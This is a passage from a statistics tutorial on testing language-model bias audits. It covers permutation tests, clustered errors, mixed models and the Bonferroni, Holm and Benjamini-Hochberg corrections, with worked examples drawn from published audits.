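When an auditor applies both labels to every prompt, the test should shuffle labels only within each prompt. *MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) describes a benchmark of anti-Muslim bias with 1,200 base prompts. It adds news articles before 200 of them to test whether reports of recent conflicts make the model associate Muslims with violence more often than neutral news does. The model replies five times, and the prompt's score is the share of replies that a classifier labels violent.

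The draft's permutation test shuffles the labels "neutral" and "recent conflict" within each prompt 10,000 times. The unit is therefore the prompt, and with one score per prompt and condition, this is a sign-flip test. The draft computes the p-value as b/B rather than (b + 1)/(B + 1). Its numerical results are placeholders, so only the design is useful so far.

*Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) uses a similar design to test whether errors in a prompt change a model's bias. Each item has one value for the clean prompts and one for the prompts with errors. For most items, each value covers two prompts that list the answer options in different orders. The test swaps the two conditions for a whole item at once, and its p-value includes the add-one correction.

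Shuffling single replies within a prompt is also valid, but for a narrower question. *AgentProv* (2026) compares the tools that a model chooses through two API endpoints, to check whether a provider is serving the model it should be. For each prompt template, the test pools the replies from both endpoints and randomly reassigns them to the endpoints. This shuffle is valid because, if the endpoints behave identically, each reply could have come from either one.

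In a bias audit, this kind of shuffle can give a tiny p-value from a single prompt. Suppose a model gives ten non-violent replies after neutral news and ten violent ones after conflict news. Only 2 of the 184,756 ways to divide the 20 replies are this extreme, so the p-value is about 0.00001. This is strong evidence that the news changes the model's replies to that prompt, but it is not evidence about other prompts.

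### Clustered standard errors and mixed models

An auditor can also keep every score and correct the standard error instead. A cluster is a set of related scores, such as all replies to one question. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, whose square is

SE² = s²/n + (1/n²) × Σ (xᵢ − m)(xⱼ − m)

Here n is the number of scores, m is their mean and s² is their variance. The sum covers every ordered pair of different scores in the same cluster. If the scores in a cluster are unrelated, the products tend to cancel, leaving the ordinary standard error. If they are identical, the result is the same as if each cluster contained a single score.

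Scoring each of the 180 repeated replies as 1 for men's and 0 for women's gives a mean of 0.67. The ordinary standard error is 0.035, and the clustered one is 0.111, the same as for 18 single replies. Using the clustered error, the mean is 1.5 standard errors from 0.5, for a p-value of 0.13. This is lower than the exact p-value of 0.24 because the formula is a large-sample approximation, which is less reliable with only 18 clusters.

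Miller applied the formula to Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each reading passage, and MGSM has the same maths problems in several languages. The last column, calculated from the ratio, gives the false-positive rate of a 0.05-level test that ignores the clusters.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered / ordinary standard error | False-positive rate |
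|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 52% |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 30% |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 7% |

The 9,622 DROP questions are about as informative as 1,030 independent ones. The correction for questions that share a passage is small for RACE-H, which has fewer questions per passage and less similar scores within each passage. An auditor can't know the size of the correction without calculating it, and *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing model evaluations, includes the calculation.

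The auditor still has to decide what belongs in a cluster. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) puts a prompt, its paraphrases and every reply to them into one cluster. For one of its measurements, counting each data row separately would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold.

A mixed-effects model handles related scores by estimating an offset for each unit. In *Safety Alignment Illusion*, Bhatnagar (2026) tested ten models for Indian stereotypes about caste, religion and other characteristics, using the same prompts in six languages. The 14,988 scores are not independent, because a prompt that elicits a strong stereotype in Hindi is likely to do so in Tamil too. Bhatnagar's model treats each score as the sum of an average for the language, an offset for the prompt and random noise. It assumes the offsets follow a normal distribution and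 estimates how widely they vary.

The way an audit combines scores can still change its conclusion. Among the open-source models, Bhatnagar's pairwise tests found less bias in English than in any of the other five languages. But the average bias score for English was 1.40, higher than the averages for Marathi, Tamil and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English). A likely reason is that the averages count every negative score as zero, whereas the tests appear to use the raw scores.

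Mixed models are most useful when two kinds of unit are crossed. Vohra and Ravikiran sent many requests, but built them from only 12 base applications in each domain and 40 names, five for each combination of race and gender. In the one-at-a-time formats, every name appears on every application, so averaging by name does not account for the applications, and vice versa. Their regression includes an offset for each application, each name, and each set of candidates that the models ranked together. They also repeated the analysis, leaving out each name and each application in turn.

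An offset for an application raises or lowers every candidate's score equally, so it doesn't allow for a race gap that is large on some applications and absent on others. To generalise the gap to new applications, the auditor needs a second offset that lets the gap vary by application, which is hard to estimate from 12 applications.

With few applications, it is also easy to compare unlike groups. In the part of the hiring data where Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions, the Black and White names had appeared on different applications. The race contrast seemed to reverse there, with a raw effect of −0.32, but comparing names on the same applications shrank the effect to −0.01.

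### Which prompts, names and signals a result covers

The choice of unit determines which population a result describes:

| Unit | What a small p-value is evidence about |
|---|---|
| Replies, within each prompt | The model's behaviour on these prompts |
| Prompts | Other prompts of the same kind |
| Names | Other names that signal the same group |

Psychologists call treating a sample of test items as if it were the whole population of interest the "fixed-effect fallacy". *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) applies the term to language models, where researchers often take a single reply as representative of all the replies a model might give to a prompt.

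No unit in the table is always correct. If the 180 replies to the 18 Olympic questions had been independent draws, the p-value of 0.00001 would have been valid evidence that the model favours men on those 18 questions. An auditor checking a fixed set of prompts, such as the forms in a company's hiring software, may need only this kind of evidence, but most audits make claims about a model in general.

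In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) inserted the names of politicians, countries and companies into thousands of sentences and measured how each name changed a model's classification of the sentence. The audit covers 16 models, three languages and four prompt formats, for about 1.9 billion data points. At that scale, almost any difference would be statistically significant if each score counted as an observation. They therefore averaged the scores for each entity and tested the averages for 984 politicians, 228 countries and 1,200 companies. A politician's average can combine almost 800,000 data points, but it counts as one observation.

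The individual politician is the right unit for comparing female and male politicians, because gender is a property of the individual. The right unit for comparing political alignments is less clear. Elbouanani and colleagues assigned alignment mainly by party, and their 984 politicians come from about 320 parties, so a stricter test would use one average per party. The gap between left-leaning and right-leaning politicians is almost one standard deviation, so it would probably remain significant under that test.

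The claim that instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions) reduces bias is harder to support. The reported average bias magnitudes are 0.346 for instruction-tuned models and 0.432 for base models, with a p-value below 0.01. But instruction tuning is a property of the model, and the audit has only four base models, each with a tuned counterpart. A sign-flip test on four pairs can't give a two-sided p-value below 2/16, or 0.125. The small reported p-value is evidence that the difference holds across entities for these 16 models, but not that tuning would reduce bias in other models.

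Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, checked whether clustering by job posting changed their results. They gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidates, four for each of 6,006 postings. The candidates in each pair differed only in having a distinctively Black or White name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, favoured the White candidate in 953 pairs and the Black candidate in 443. Every newer model either showed no significant gap or favoured Black candidates. Gao, Jiang and Yan first used McNemar's test, which treats the pairs as independent. When they instead averaged the differences within each posting and tested one number per posting, their main conclusions did not change.

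That check tests whether the result holds for other job postings, but not for other names. Gao and colleagues drew the names from published lists and reused them across postings, and each name signals one race. If a few names on one list have unusually high or low callback rates for reasons unrelated to race, their effect will recur in hundreds of postings. Shuffling whole names would reveal this, but averaging by posting will not.

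A test across names still gives no evidence about other ways of signalling a group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for advice about health, salaries and the law. They used four cues to signal that the user was Black or White: a first name, African American Vernacular English, an earlier conversation or an explicit label. For gender, they used every cue except dialect.

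The cues disagreed even about the direction of the bias. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, Black users got better outcomes under at least one cue and White users did under another, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. The count for gender was also eight of nine. A single cue differed from the majority direction across cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. The reversals are stronger evidence than these rates, because the majority direction isn't necessarily correct and a cue with almost no effect can land on either side by chance.

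One reason for the disagreement is that the cues differ in strength. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified 99.3% of Black users from an explicit label, but only 9.7% from dialect and 8.6% to 35.6% from names, depending on the list of names. The cues also change other features of the prompt. For example, dialect lowers its reading level, which was also associated with the models' answers.

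The high correlation between the name lists is weak evidence that they would agree on a racial gap. Three lists with few names in common changed the models' answers in nearly the same way, with a correlation of about 0.99. But Black and White names also had a correlation of about 0.99 with each other, so the figure mostly reflects the effect of mentioning any name at all.

Adding more names can't resolve the disagreement between cues, and four cues are too few to treat as a sample of all the ways a user might reveal their race. A sign-flip test on four cues has a minimum p-value of 0.125, the same as one on four pairs of models. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues and reporting each result separately, along with the range. An audit that varies only names can show how a model responds to those names, but a general claim about how the model treats Black and White users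 requires other cues as well.

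## The false discovery rate and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

Without correction, the Olympic audit's 18 tests would have about a 60% chance of at least one false positive if every null hypothesis were true and the tests were independent. A correction for multiple tests lowers the significance cut-off, which reduces that risk but also causes the audit to miss some real differences. The right cut-off depends on which kind of error the auditor wants to limit.

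### Counting false findings

Suppose an audit rejects R null hypotheses, and V of those rejections are false. The auditor knows R but never V. Statisticians use three quantities to describe the errors:

- The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability that V is at least 1. A family is the set of tests that the auditor corrects together.
- The false discovery proportion is V/R, or zero if the audit rejects nothing. It is the share of false findings in one particular audit.
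- The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of that proportion, meaning its average over many repetitions of the audit.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, gave the FDR this definition and proved that a simple procedure controls it.

When the FDR is 5%, the false discovery proportion in a single audit can still be higher. If an audit reports nine biased scores and one is wrong, the proportion is 1/9, or 11%, though the auditor cannot know this. Suppose every repetition of this audit reported nine findings, with either one false finding or none. Since 0.45 × 1/9 = 0.05, an FDR of 5% would then mean that 45% of the repetitions contained a false finding, which is an FWER of 45%.

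The FDR and the FWER are equal when every null hypothesis is true. Any finding is then false, so the proportion of false findings is 1 if the audit finds something and 0 if it doesn't. An auditor who controls the FDR at 5% will therefore report a bias in at most 5% of audits of completely unbiased models. When some null hypotheses are false, the FDR is no larger than the FWER and can be much smaller, so any method that controls the FWER also controls the FDR.

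The FDR is the average proportion of false findings across all audits, with audits that find nothing counted as zero. Benjamini and Hochberg considered averaging only over audits with at least one finding, but that average is 100% whenever all the null hypotheses are true, and no procedure can lower it. So if most models were unbiased and auditors published only when they found something, far more than 5% of the published findings could be false, even if every auditor controlled the FDR at 5%.

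### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction controls the FWER by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, m. With 18 tests at the 0.05 level, the cut-off is 0.05/18, or about 0.0028. Each true null hypothesis has at most that probability of being rejected, so the probability of at least one false rejection across the 18 tests is at most 0.05.

Holm's method also controls the FWER but can reject more hypotheses than Bonferroni. The auditor sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), the next with 0.05/(m − 2) and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold and rejecting the hypotheses before it. To see why this controls the FWER, let m₀ be the number of true null hypotheses. When the method reaches the smallest p-value among them, at least m₀ hypotheses are still untested, so the threshold is at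 most 0.05/m₀. The probability that any of the m₀ p-values is that small is at most 0.05. Holm's method rejects everything that Bonferroni rejects, so the only reason to prefer Bonferroni is simplicity.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) controls the FDR at a level q that the auditor chooses in advance:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value at rank k the threshold (k/m) × q.
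3. Find the largest rank whose p-value is at or below its threshold.
4. Reject the hypothesis at that rank and every hypothesis ranked above it in the list, with a smaller p-value.

R. J. Simes described the rule in 1986 as an exploratory method, and G. Hommel showed in 1988 that it does not control the FWER. Benjamini and Hochberg later showed that it controls the false discovery rate.

### Eighteen p-values worked through

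Suppose an audit of six models on three metrics gives these 18 invented p-values: 0.0001, 0.0002, 0.0005, 0.001, 0.003, 0.004, 0.008, 0.023, 0.024, 0.03, 0.11, 0.20, 0.34, 0.41, 0.55, 0.68, 0.80 and 0.95. The table shows the first eleven, with q and the significance level both set to 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | BH threshold | BH-adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0028 | 0.0028 | 0.0018 |
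| 2 | 0.0002 | 0.0029 | 0.0056 | 0.0018 |
| 3 | 0.0005 | 0.0031 | 0.0083 | 0.0030 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.0033 | 0.0111 | 0.0045 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.0036 | 0.0139 | 0.0108 |
| 6 | 0.004 | 0.0038 | 0.0167 | 0.0120 |
| 7 | 0.008 | 0.0042 | 0.0194 | 0.0206 |
| 8 | 0.023 | 0.0045 | 0.0222 | 0.0480 |
| 9 | 0.024 | 0.0050 | 0.0250 | 0.0480 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.0056 | 0.0278 | 0.0540 |
| 11 | 0.11 | 0.0063 | 0.0306 | 0.1800 |

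Without correction, the auditor rejects ten hypotheses. Bonferroni rejects four, because the fifth-smallest p-value, 0.003, is just above its threshold of 0.0028. Holm rejects five, because its threshold is 0.0036 at the fifth rank, and stops at the sixth. BH rejects nine.

BH rejects every null hypothesis up to the largest rank whose p-value is below its threshold. Here that is the ninth, with a p-value of 0.024 and a threshold of 0.025. BH therefore also rejects the eighth, even though its p-value of 0.023 is above its own threshold of 0.0222. A program that stops at the first p-value above its threshold does not implement BH correctly, and would report seven findings here instead of nine.

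The last column gives the BH-adjusted p-value, which is the smallest q at which BH would reject the hypothesis. The adjustment multiplies each p-value by m and divides it by its rank. If a larger rank gives a smaller result, the smaller result is used. The eighth p-value gives 0.023 × 18/8, or 0.052, but the ninth gives 0.024 × 18/9, or 0.048, so both have an adjusted value of 0.048. Readers can apply a different q directly to this column. At 0.10, for example, BH would reject ten hypotheses.

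Benjamini and Hochberg illustrated the procedure with a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart-attack patients. The trial's investigators had compared the treatments on 15 outcomes after treatment began, without correcting for multiple testing, and nine of the p-values were below 0.05. They concluded that one treatment substantially lowered deaths in hospital, with a p-value of 0.0095. Bonferroni rejects three of the 15 null hypotheses, but not the one about deaths. BH rejects those three and the one about deaths, because its p-value is the fourth smallest and is below the threshold for that rank, 4/15 × 0.05, or 0.013.

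BH can also narrow the reconstruction of GPT-4o's score in the Olympic audit. If nine of Biester's 18 tests were significant, as the asterisks indicate, then every starred score had an uncorrected p-value of at most 0.025. GPT-4o gave about 19 more men-only than women-only replies. In a two-sided test, that difference gives a p-value of 0.025 or less only if there were at most about 65 one-gender replies, so GPT-4o must have listed both genders in at least about 80 of its 145 explicit replies. With a threshold of 0.05, that minimum would be only about 60.

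### Why the rule controls the FDR

BH can be read as a way of estimating what share of findings are false. Suppose an auditor rejects every hypothesis with a p-value at or below a cut-off t. A true null hypothesis has a probability of at most t of being rejected, so the expected number of false findings is at most m × t. Dividing m × t by the number of findings gives a cautious estimate of the share that are false. Benjamini and Hochberg show that BH chooses the cut-off that gives the most findings while keeping this estimate at or below q.

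In the invented family of 18 tests, a cut-off of 0.024 gives nine findings, of which at most 18 × 0.024, or 0.43, are expected to be false. That is 4.8% of the findings. The estimate exceeds 5% at a cut-off of 0.03, with 0.54 expected false findings among ten (5.4%), and at 0.023, with 0.41 among eight (5.2%). The ninth finding brings the estimate back below 5% because it barely raises the cut-off.

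This reasoning is not yet a proof, because the auditor picks the cut-off after seeing the data. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that if the tests are independent, the FDR is at most

(m₀/m) × q

where m₀ is again the number of true null hypotheses. If 12 of the 18 null hypotheses were true, the FDR at q = 0.05 would be at most 3.3%. BH is therefore stricter than it needs to be when many of the differences are real.

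Benjamini and Hochberg's proof is by induction on the number of tests, but a shorter proof considers one true null hypothesis at a time. With the other p-values fixed, let k be the number of rejections BH would make if this p-value were zero. BH then rejects this hypothesis exactly when its p-value is at most (k/m) × q, in which case it makes k rejections in total. This false rejection has probability at most (k/m) × q and makes up 1/k of the findings, so it adds at most q/m to the FDR. Summing over the m₀ true null hypotheses gives an FDR of at most (m₀/m) × q.

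The ninth hypothesis in the invented family shows how the terms cancel. If its p-value were zero, BH would still reject nine hypotheses, so k is 9 and the cut-off is 0.025. If the hypothesis were a true null, its p-value would fall below this cut-off 2.5% of the time, and it would then be one of nine rejections. Its contribution to the false discovery rate would be 0.025/9, which equals 0.05/18, or about 0.0028.

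The proof that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate assumes that the tests are independent and that, under the null hypothesis, the probability of a p-value at or below any threshold t is at most t. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the guarantee also holds under a form of positive dependence.

### The case for the FDR in bias audits

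The choice between the FDR and the FWER depends on how people will use the findings. The argument for the FDR has four premises, each of which fits some audits better than others.

One premise of false-discovery-rate control is that readers draw a conclusion from the findings as a whole, so one false finding doesn't overturn it. Benjamini and Hochberg give the example of comparing a new treatment with the standard one on many outcomes. The new treatment can be better overall even if one of the apparent improvements is due to chance. Similarly, Biester's main conclusion, that models tend to favour men when the question leaves the gender open, rests on several results marked significant and would still hold if one of them were false.

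The argument also depends on a false finding doing less harm in a long list than in a short one. This is true if the harm is wasted effort, since a developer who investigates 20 reported biases and finds that one was spurious has wasted about 5% of the work. It is less true if each finding affects a different company, because a vendor wrongly accused of bias is no better off when the other 19 accusations are correct.

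The strongest argument for BH is that missing a real bias also matters, and FWER methods miss more real biases as the number of tests grows. In Benjamini and Hochberg's simulations of 32 tests, in which every null hypothesis was false and the effects ranged from 1.25 to 5 standard errors, Bonferroni detected 42% of the effects and BH detected 65%. With only four tests, two of which had true null hypotheses, Bonferroni detected 62% of the real effects and BH detected 70%. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) uses BH for this reason and describes it as much less conservative than FWER methods and suited to exploratory work with many tests.

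The last premise is that someone will check the findings before acting on them. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), which tests hiring software, applies BH at 0.05 to as many as 90 combinations of a metric and a changed detail in the application, then classes each result as a pass, a failure or a case to investigate. A false finding marked for investigation takes some time to check, but a false failure could do more damage because the risk score in the final report gives failures three times as much weight as cases to investigate.

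### When a finding accuses one model

The FDR is hardest to justify when an audit is used to claim that a single named model is biased. A buyer may reject a model because of one row in the table, and the model's developer will care only about that row. The FDR is an average over the whole list, so it does not limit the probability that this row is wrong.

Benjamini and Hochberg accept that the FWER matters when a single error is likely to make the overall conclusion wrong. Their example is researchers comparing several new treatments with a standard one to choose a single winner from those that seem better. An auditor who tests ten models and publishes the headline "Model X is biased" is in a similar position.

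The findings in a BH list also differ in reliability. Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2022) point out in *The edge of discovery* that the FDR is the probability that a randomly chosen finding is false, whereas the finding with the largest p-value is usually the most doubtful. They repeated the simulations from the 1995 paper and found settings in which BH controlled the FDR at 5%, but the finding with the largest p-value was false more than 30% of the time.

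For example, the seven smallest p-values in the invented family are all 0.008 or less. Raising the cut-off from 0.008 to 0.024 adds two findings, but up to 18 × 0.016, or 0.29, of them are expected to be false. By this rough estimate, as many as 14% of findings in that range would be false, compared with 4.8% for the whole list. The two weaker findings pass only because the seven stronger ones raise the threshold. If the other 17 scores had all been close to zero bias, the threshold for a p-value of 0.024 would have been 0.0028. Whether one model is found to be biased can therefore depend on how biased the other models are.

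The heart-attack trial has the same weakness. The claim about deaths is the most important of the four findings, but it is the last to pass the BH procedure. Benjamini and Hochberg write that BH supports this claim "with appropriate confidence", but their theorem applies only to the four findings as a group.

Soloff and colleagues propose a procedure that limits the probability that the weakest finding is false. The auditor subtracts (k/m) × ℓ from the p-value at each rank k, where ℓ is the chosen level, and rejects every hypothesis up to the rank where the difference is lowest. In the invented family, that is rank 6 at ℓ = 0.05, so the procedure keeps six findings, one more than Holm and three fewer than BH. At ℓ = 0.10 it keeps seven. Soloff and colleagues recommend a looser level than an auditor would use for BH, because the limit applies to the weakest finding instead of the average one.

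Researchers have nevertheless used the FDR to single out organisations. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 invented job applications with distinctively Black or white names to 108 of the largest US employers. At an FDR of 5%, they identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants. On average, about one company in a list of that length would be there by mistake, and nobody could say which. The list is acceptable as evidence that discrimination is concentrated in certain firms, but it is a weak basis for penalising any one of the 23.

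An audit can serve both purposes by reporting both corrections. In the invented family, the auditor could name the five scores that pass Holm as individual findings and list the four that pass only BH as results to check with new prompts.

### Audits that control the FWER, and one that reports both

May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, extended the word-embedding association test to whole sentences and applied it to seven models, including BERT and GPT. They corrected for all tests and models together using Holm's method at the 0.01 level. Of the 98 results in their main table, 45 were significant at 0.01 before correction and 27 afterwards.

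The correction changed one of their conclusions. They had tested for a "double bind", in which people see women who clearly succeed in a male-dominated job as less likable and women whose success is unclear as less competent. Twelve of these results were significant before correction and two afterwards. Both came from control sentences that didn't mention the job, so they were evidence of an association between women and incompetence, not of a double bind.

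Some of the results that lost significance after correction may have been real. On single words, three models associated male names with careers and female names with family, with effect sizes between 1.78 and 1.84, the largest in the table. None of these remained significant under Holm's method, although smaller effects measured on whole sentences did. With eight names on each side, as in the original test, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/12,870, or about 0.00008, and correcting for well over a hundred tests at the 0.01 level requires a p-value of about that size.

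Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, also controlled the FWER. They asked 14 models to rate 10,000 invented Indian personas and looked for pairs of identities whose combined effect differed from the sum of their separate effects. Each model required 738 tests. They generated 2,000 data sets without any such interaction, instead of using Holm's method, and recorded the largest standardized score among the 738 pairs in each. A pair counted as a finding only if its real score exceeded 95% of those maxima. The 13 open models had an average of 22 such pairs.

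Rahul and colleagues lost little power by using the stricter standard, because they had so much data. When they planted interactions of known size in simulated scores, the method recovered 84% of them. In simulated data with no interactions, it produced a false finding in 8.7% of data sets when they combined the answers into nine trait scores, and in 4.7% when they kept the answers separate. The figure rose to 20% when they rounded the answers to a questionnaire scale, because rounding creates small interactions. The nominal 5% is therefore only approximate here, even for a method designed to control the FWER.

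Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, report both corrections. They asked three models to explain why a person had succeeded or failed, with four possible reasons: effort, ability, the difficulty of the task or luck. The score was the probability that the model gave to effort and ability minus the probability it gave to difficulty and luck. They tested whether this score differed from zero for each group and type of situation, treating BH as the main analysis and Holm as a stricter check. These are the results for nationality, with the totals for all three dimensions (nationality, race and religion) in the last row:

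| Model | Tests | Uncorrected | BH | Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | 600 | 478 | 472 | 372 |
| Qwen 32B | 600 | 477 | 470 | 381 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 300 | 256 | 252 | 219 |
| All models and dimensions | 2,940 | 2,412 | 2,391 | 2,015 |

BH removed only 21 of the 2,412 uncorrected findings, because its cut-off rises with the number of findings. With 472 rejections among 600 tests, the cut-off is 472/600 × 0.05, or 0.039, which is close to the uncorrected 0.05. Holm's cut-off after 372 rejections is only 0.05/228, or about 0.0002. When most null hypotheses are false, few true ones remain to produce false findings, so a lenient cut-off is appropriate for controlling the FDR.

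These counts are weak evidence of bias with any correction, because a correction limits false rejections but doesn't change the hypothesis being tested. The null hypothesis is that the model favours internal reasons (effort and ability) and external ones (difficulty and luck) equally. A model that credited everyone's success to effort would treat all groups alike, yet the test would reject the null hypothesis for every group. A test for bias has to compare scores between groups.

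### How many shuffles a corrected audit needs

A permutation test with B random shuffles can't give a p-value below 1/(B + 1). If only one of the m scores is biased, BH compares its p-value with q/m, the same threshold as Bonferroni. The audit can detect it only if

1/(B + 1) ≤ q/m, which means B ≥ m/q − 1

Some tests double a one-sided p-value to get a two-sided one. Their smallest possible p-value is 2/(B + 1), so they need about twice as many shuffles. The table gives the minimum number of shuffles at q = 0.05.

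| Tests in the family | Shuffles needed | Shuffles needed if the p-value is doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 359 | 719 |
| 90 | 1,799 | 3,599 |
| 113 | 2,259 | 4,519 |
| 738 | 14,759 | 29,519 |

Biester's 10,000 shuffles are more than enough for 18 tests and would allow a single discovery among up to 500. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), which looks for features of a question that are associated with a language model's errors, uses 499,999 shuffles per audit, enough for 25,000 tests.

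The minimum of 359 shuffles makes a lone discovery possible but does not guarantee it. Suppose a biased score has an exact p-value of 0.001, below the threshold of 0.0028 for a lone discovery among 18 tests. With 359 shuffles, the audit detects the bias only if no shuffled score is at least as extreme as the observed one, which happens about 70% of the time. With 10,000 shuffles, about ten will be that extreme, so the estimated p-value will be close to 0.001 and the audit will almost certainly detect the bias.

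*The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) shows what happens when the number of resamples is too low. The study tested 113 associations between measures of a conversation with a chatbot and labels such as "manipulative" on the chatbot's replies. The p-values came from a bootstrap that resampled whole conversations 2,000 times, and each was double a one-sided value, so the smallest possible was 2/2,001, or about 0.0010. The first three BH thresholds for 113 tests are 0.0004, 0.0009 and 0.0013. The smallest possible p-value is above the first two, so no p-value can pass at rank one or two, and the procedure reports either no findings or at least three.

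In Schessl's simulated studies, the result was a sharp loss of power when few associations were real:

| Real associations in the study | Simulated studies | Real associations detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 1 of 87 |
| 2 | 220 | 32 of 440 |
| 3 | 439 | 1,307 of 1,317 |

The associations were equally strong in all three rows. The coarse p-values did not create extra false findings. The 4,000 simulated studies without real associations produced no findings, although a procedure at the 5% level could have produced false findings in about 200 of them.

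The real data contained many associations, so the limit had little effect there. BH found 30 with 2,000 resamples and 31 when Schessl increased the number to 19,999. The additional association had been near the boundary, and its p-value fell from 0.017 to 0.011. An auditor who expects widespread bias can therefore use fewer resamples than one who suspects a single model or metric, but auditors usually can't know in advance how widespread the bias is.

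Rahul and colleagues compare each score with the largest score in each shuffled data set. This needs far fewer shuffles because the threshold for each result is 5% instead of 0.05/738, and 2,000 maxima are enough to estimate that fairly well. For paired F1 scores, the exact method of Zmigrod and colleagues needs no random shuffles.

Small samples limit how low a p-value can go, and running more shuffles doesn't help. A sign-flip test on six pairs can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.031, so a lone discovery of this kind would fail BH even in a family of two tests. Binomial tests on very few replies have the same problem. An auditor who plans to correct for 18 tests needs at least ten pairs with nonzero differences for each paired test, because a lone discovery needs a p-value no higher than 0.05/18, or 0.0028, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.0039 with nine pairs and 0.0020 with ten.

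## Which tests to correct together, and what correlated tests do to the guarantee

Every threshold in the BH procedure depends on the size of the family, the set of tests that the auditor corrects together. The auditor's choice of family can therefore change which models the auditor reports as biased.

Suppose an audit of six models on three metrics gives ten p-values below 0.001, all on the first two metrics, and one p-value of 0.03 on the third. The other seven are above 0.05. If the auditor corrects all 18 tests together at q = 0.05, the p-value of 0.03 has rank 11 and a threshold of 11/18 × 0.05, or 0.0306, so it counts as a finding. If the auditor corrects each metric separately, the same p-value is the smallest of six, so its threshold is 0.05/6, or 0.0083, and it fails. The evidence about that model is the same in both cases, and the result changes only because the joint correction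 includes the ten strong results on the other two metrics.

A large family can also make the audit miss a finding. If the only small p-value in the table is 0.006, it passes in a family of six tests but fails in a family of 18, where the threshold for a single discovery is 0.0028. An auditor who tries both families and reports the one with more findings loses the false-discovery-rate guarantee, so the auditor has to choose the family before seeing the p-values.

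Correcting all 18 tests together limits the expected share of false findings in the whole table. Correcting each metric separately limits that share within each metric, but not in the combined list. For example, if an auditor corrected 100 metrics separately at the 5% level and there was no real bias on any of them, the auditor would still report findings on about five, all false.

### Reading one column of a corrected table

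Controlling the FDR across a whole table does not control it within each part of the table. Suppose all six models are strongly biased on the first two metrics and unbiased on the third. The twelve biased scores have tiny p-values, so the smallest p-value on the third metric has rank 13 and a threshold of 0.036 (13/18 × 0.05). If the tests are independent, at least one of the six unbiased scores is falsely declared biased about 20% of the time.

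Across the whole table, the FDR is only 6/18 × 0.05, or 1.7%, because a false finding is counted alongside twelve true ones. But any finding on the third metric is false, so the FDR for that column is the chance of finding anything there, which is 20%. Someone who reads only that column, or quotes only its most surprising result, therefore faces four times the nominal 5% risk of a false finding.

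Controlling the FWER avoids this problem. If the chance of any false finding in the table is at most 5%, so is the chance of one in any part of the table, however the reader picks that part. Holm's method is therefore safer for a table that people will quote from selectively. An auditor who prefers BH should apply it separately to each part that readers will use on its own.

### What published audits treat as a family

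Basu and Chakraborty put all 330 of their tests of name, prestige and wording changes into one BH family. This suits their main conclusions, which compare kinds of bias across all models and areas of decision-making, but it makes an isolated bias hard to detect because each test covers only ten cases. If only one of the 330 tests reflected a real effect, five of its ten decisions would have to change for it to pass the correction. Four changes give a p-value of 0.0010, which passes only if the audit has at least seven findings in all. In a family of the 30 tests for one model, four changes would be enough without other findings.

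At the other extreme, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, used many small families. They asked five language models to explain adverse decisions, such as a refused loan, to the people affected, and tested whether the explanations differed between social groups. They ran BH separately for each combination of dataset, model, protected attribute (such as sex or age) and type of metric. They separated the types because the continuous metrics are averages of the yes-or-no ones.

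This is a good reason, because near-duplicate tests make BH more lenient towards the other tests in the family. Suppose a family of ten tests contains one very small p-value. A second finding then needs a p-value of at most 2/10 × 0.05, or 0.01. If the auditor adds nine more measures of the same effect, all with very small p-values, the limit for the next finding rises to 11/19 × 0.05, or 0.029.

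When tests are corrected in small families, the false findings add up across families. Van den Bulck and colleagues had ten protected attributes with enough people in both groups to compare. With five models and two types of metric, each kind of comparison gives up to 100 families. They made five kinds of comparison, so there were several hundred possible families, and each could produce a false finding up to 5% of the time. They report 59 significant disparities. Some are probably false, although many families had too little variation to test.

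Disparities are more convincing when several comparisons support them. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 told 38% of non-white law-school applicants, but only 12% of white ones, that race or gender had played no part in the decision. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white and changed nothing else, the rate fell to 10%.

A third approach is to correct only within each comparison and treat the wider pattern as descriptive. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues asked three models for advice on nine topics under Chilean names that signal high or low social status. To find words that the models used more often for one group, they tested each word and applied BH across the words within each comparison. They did not correct across topics, models or metrics, and they say readers should treat patterns across topics as descriptive.

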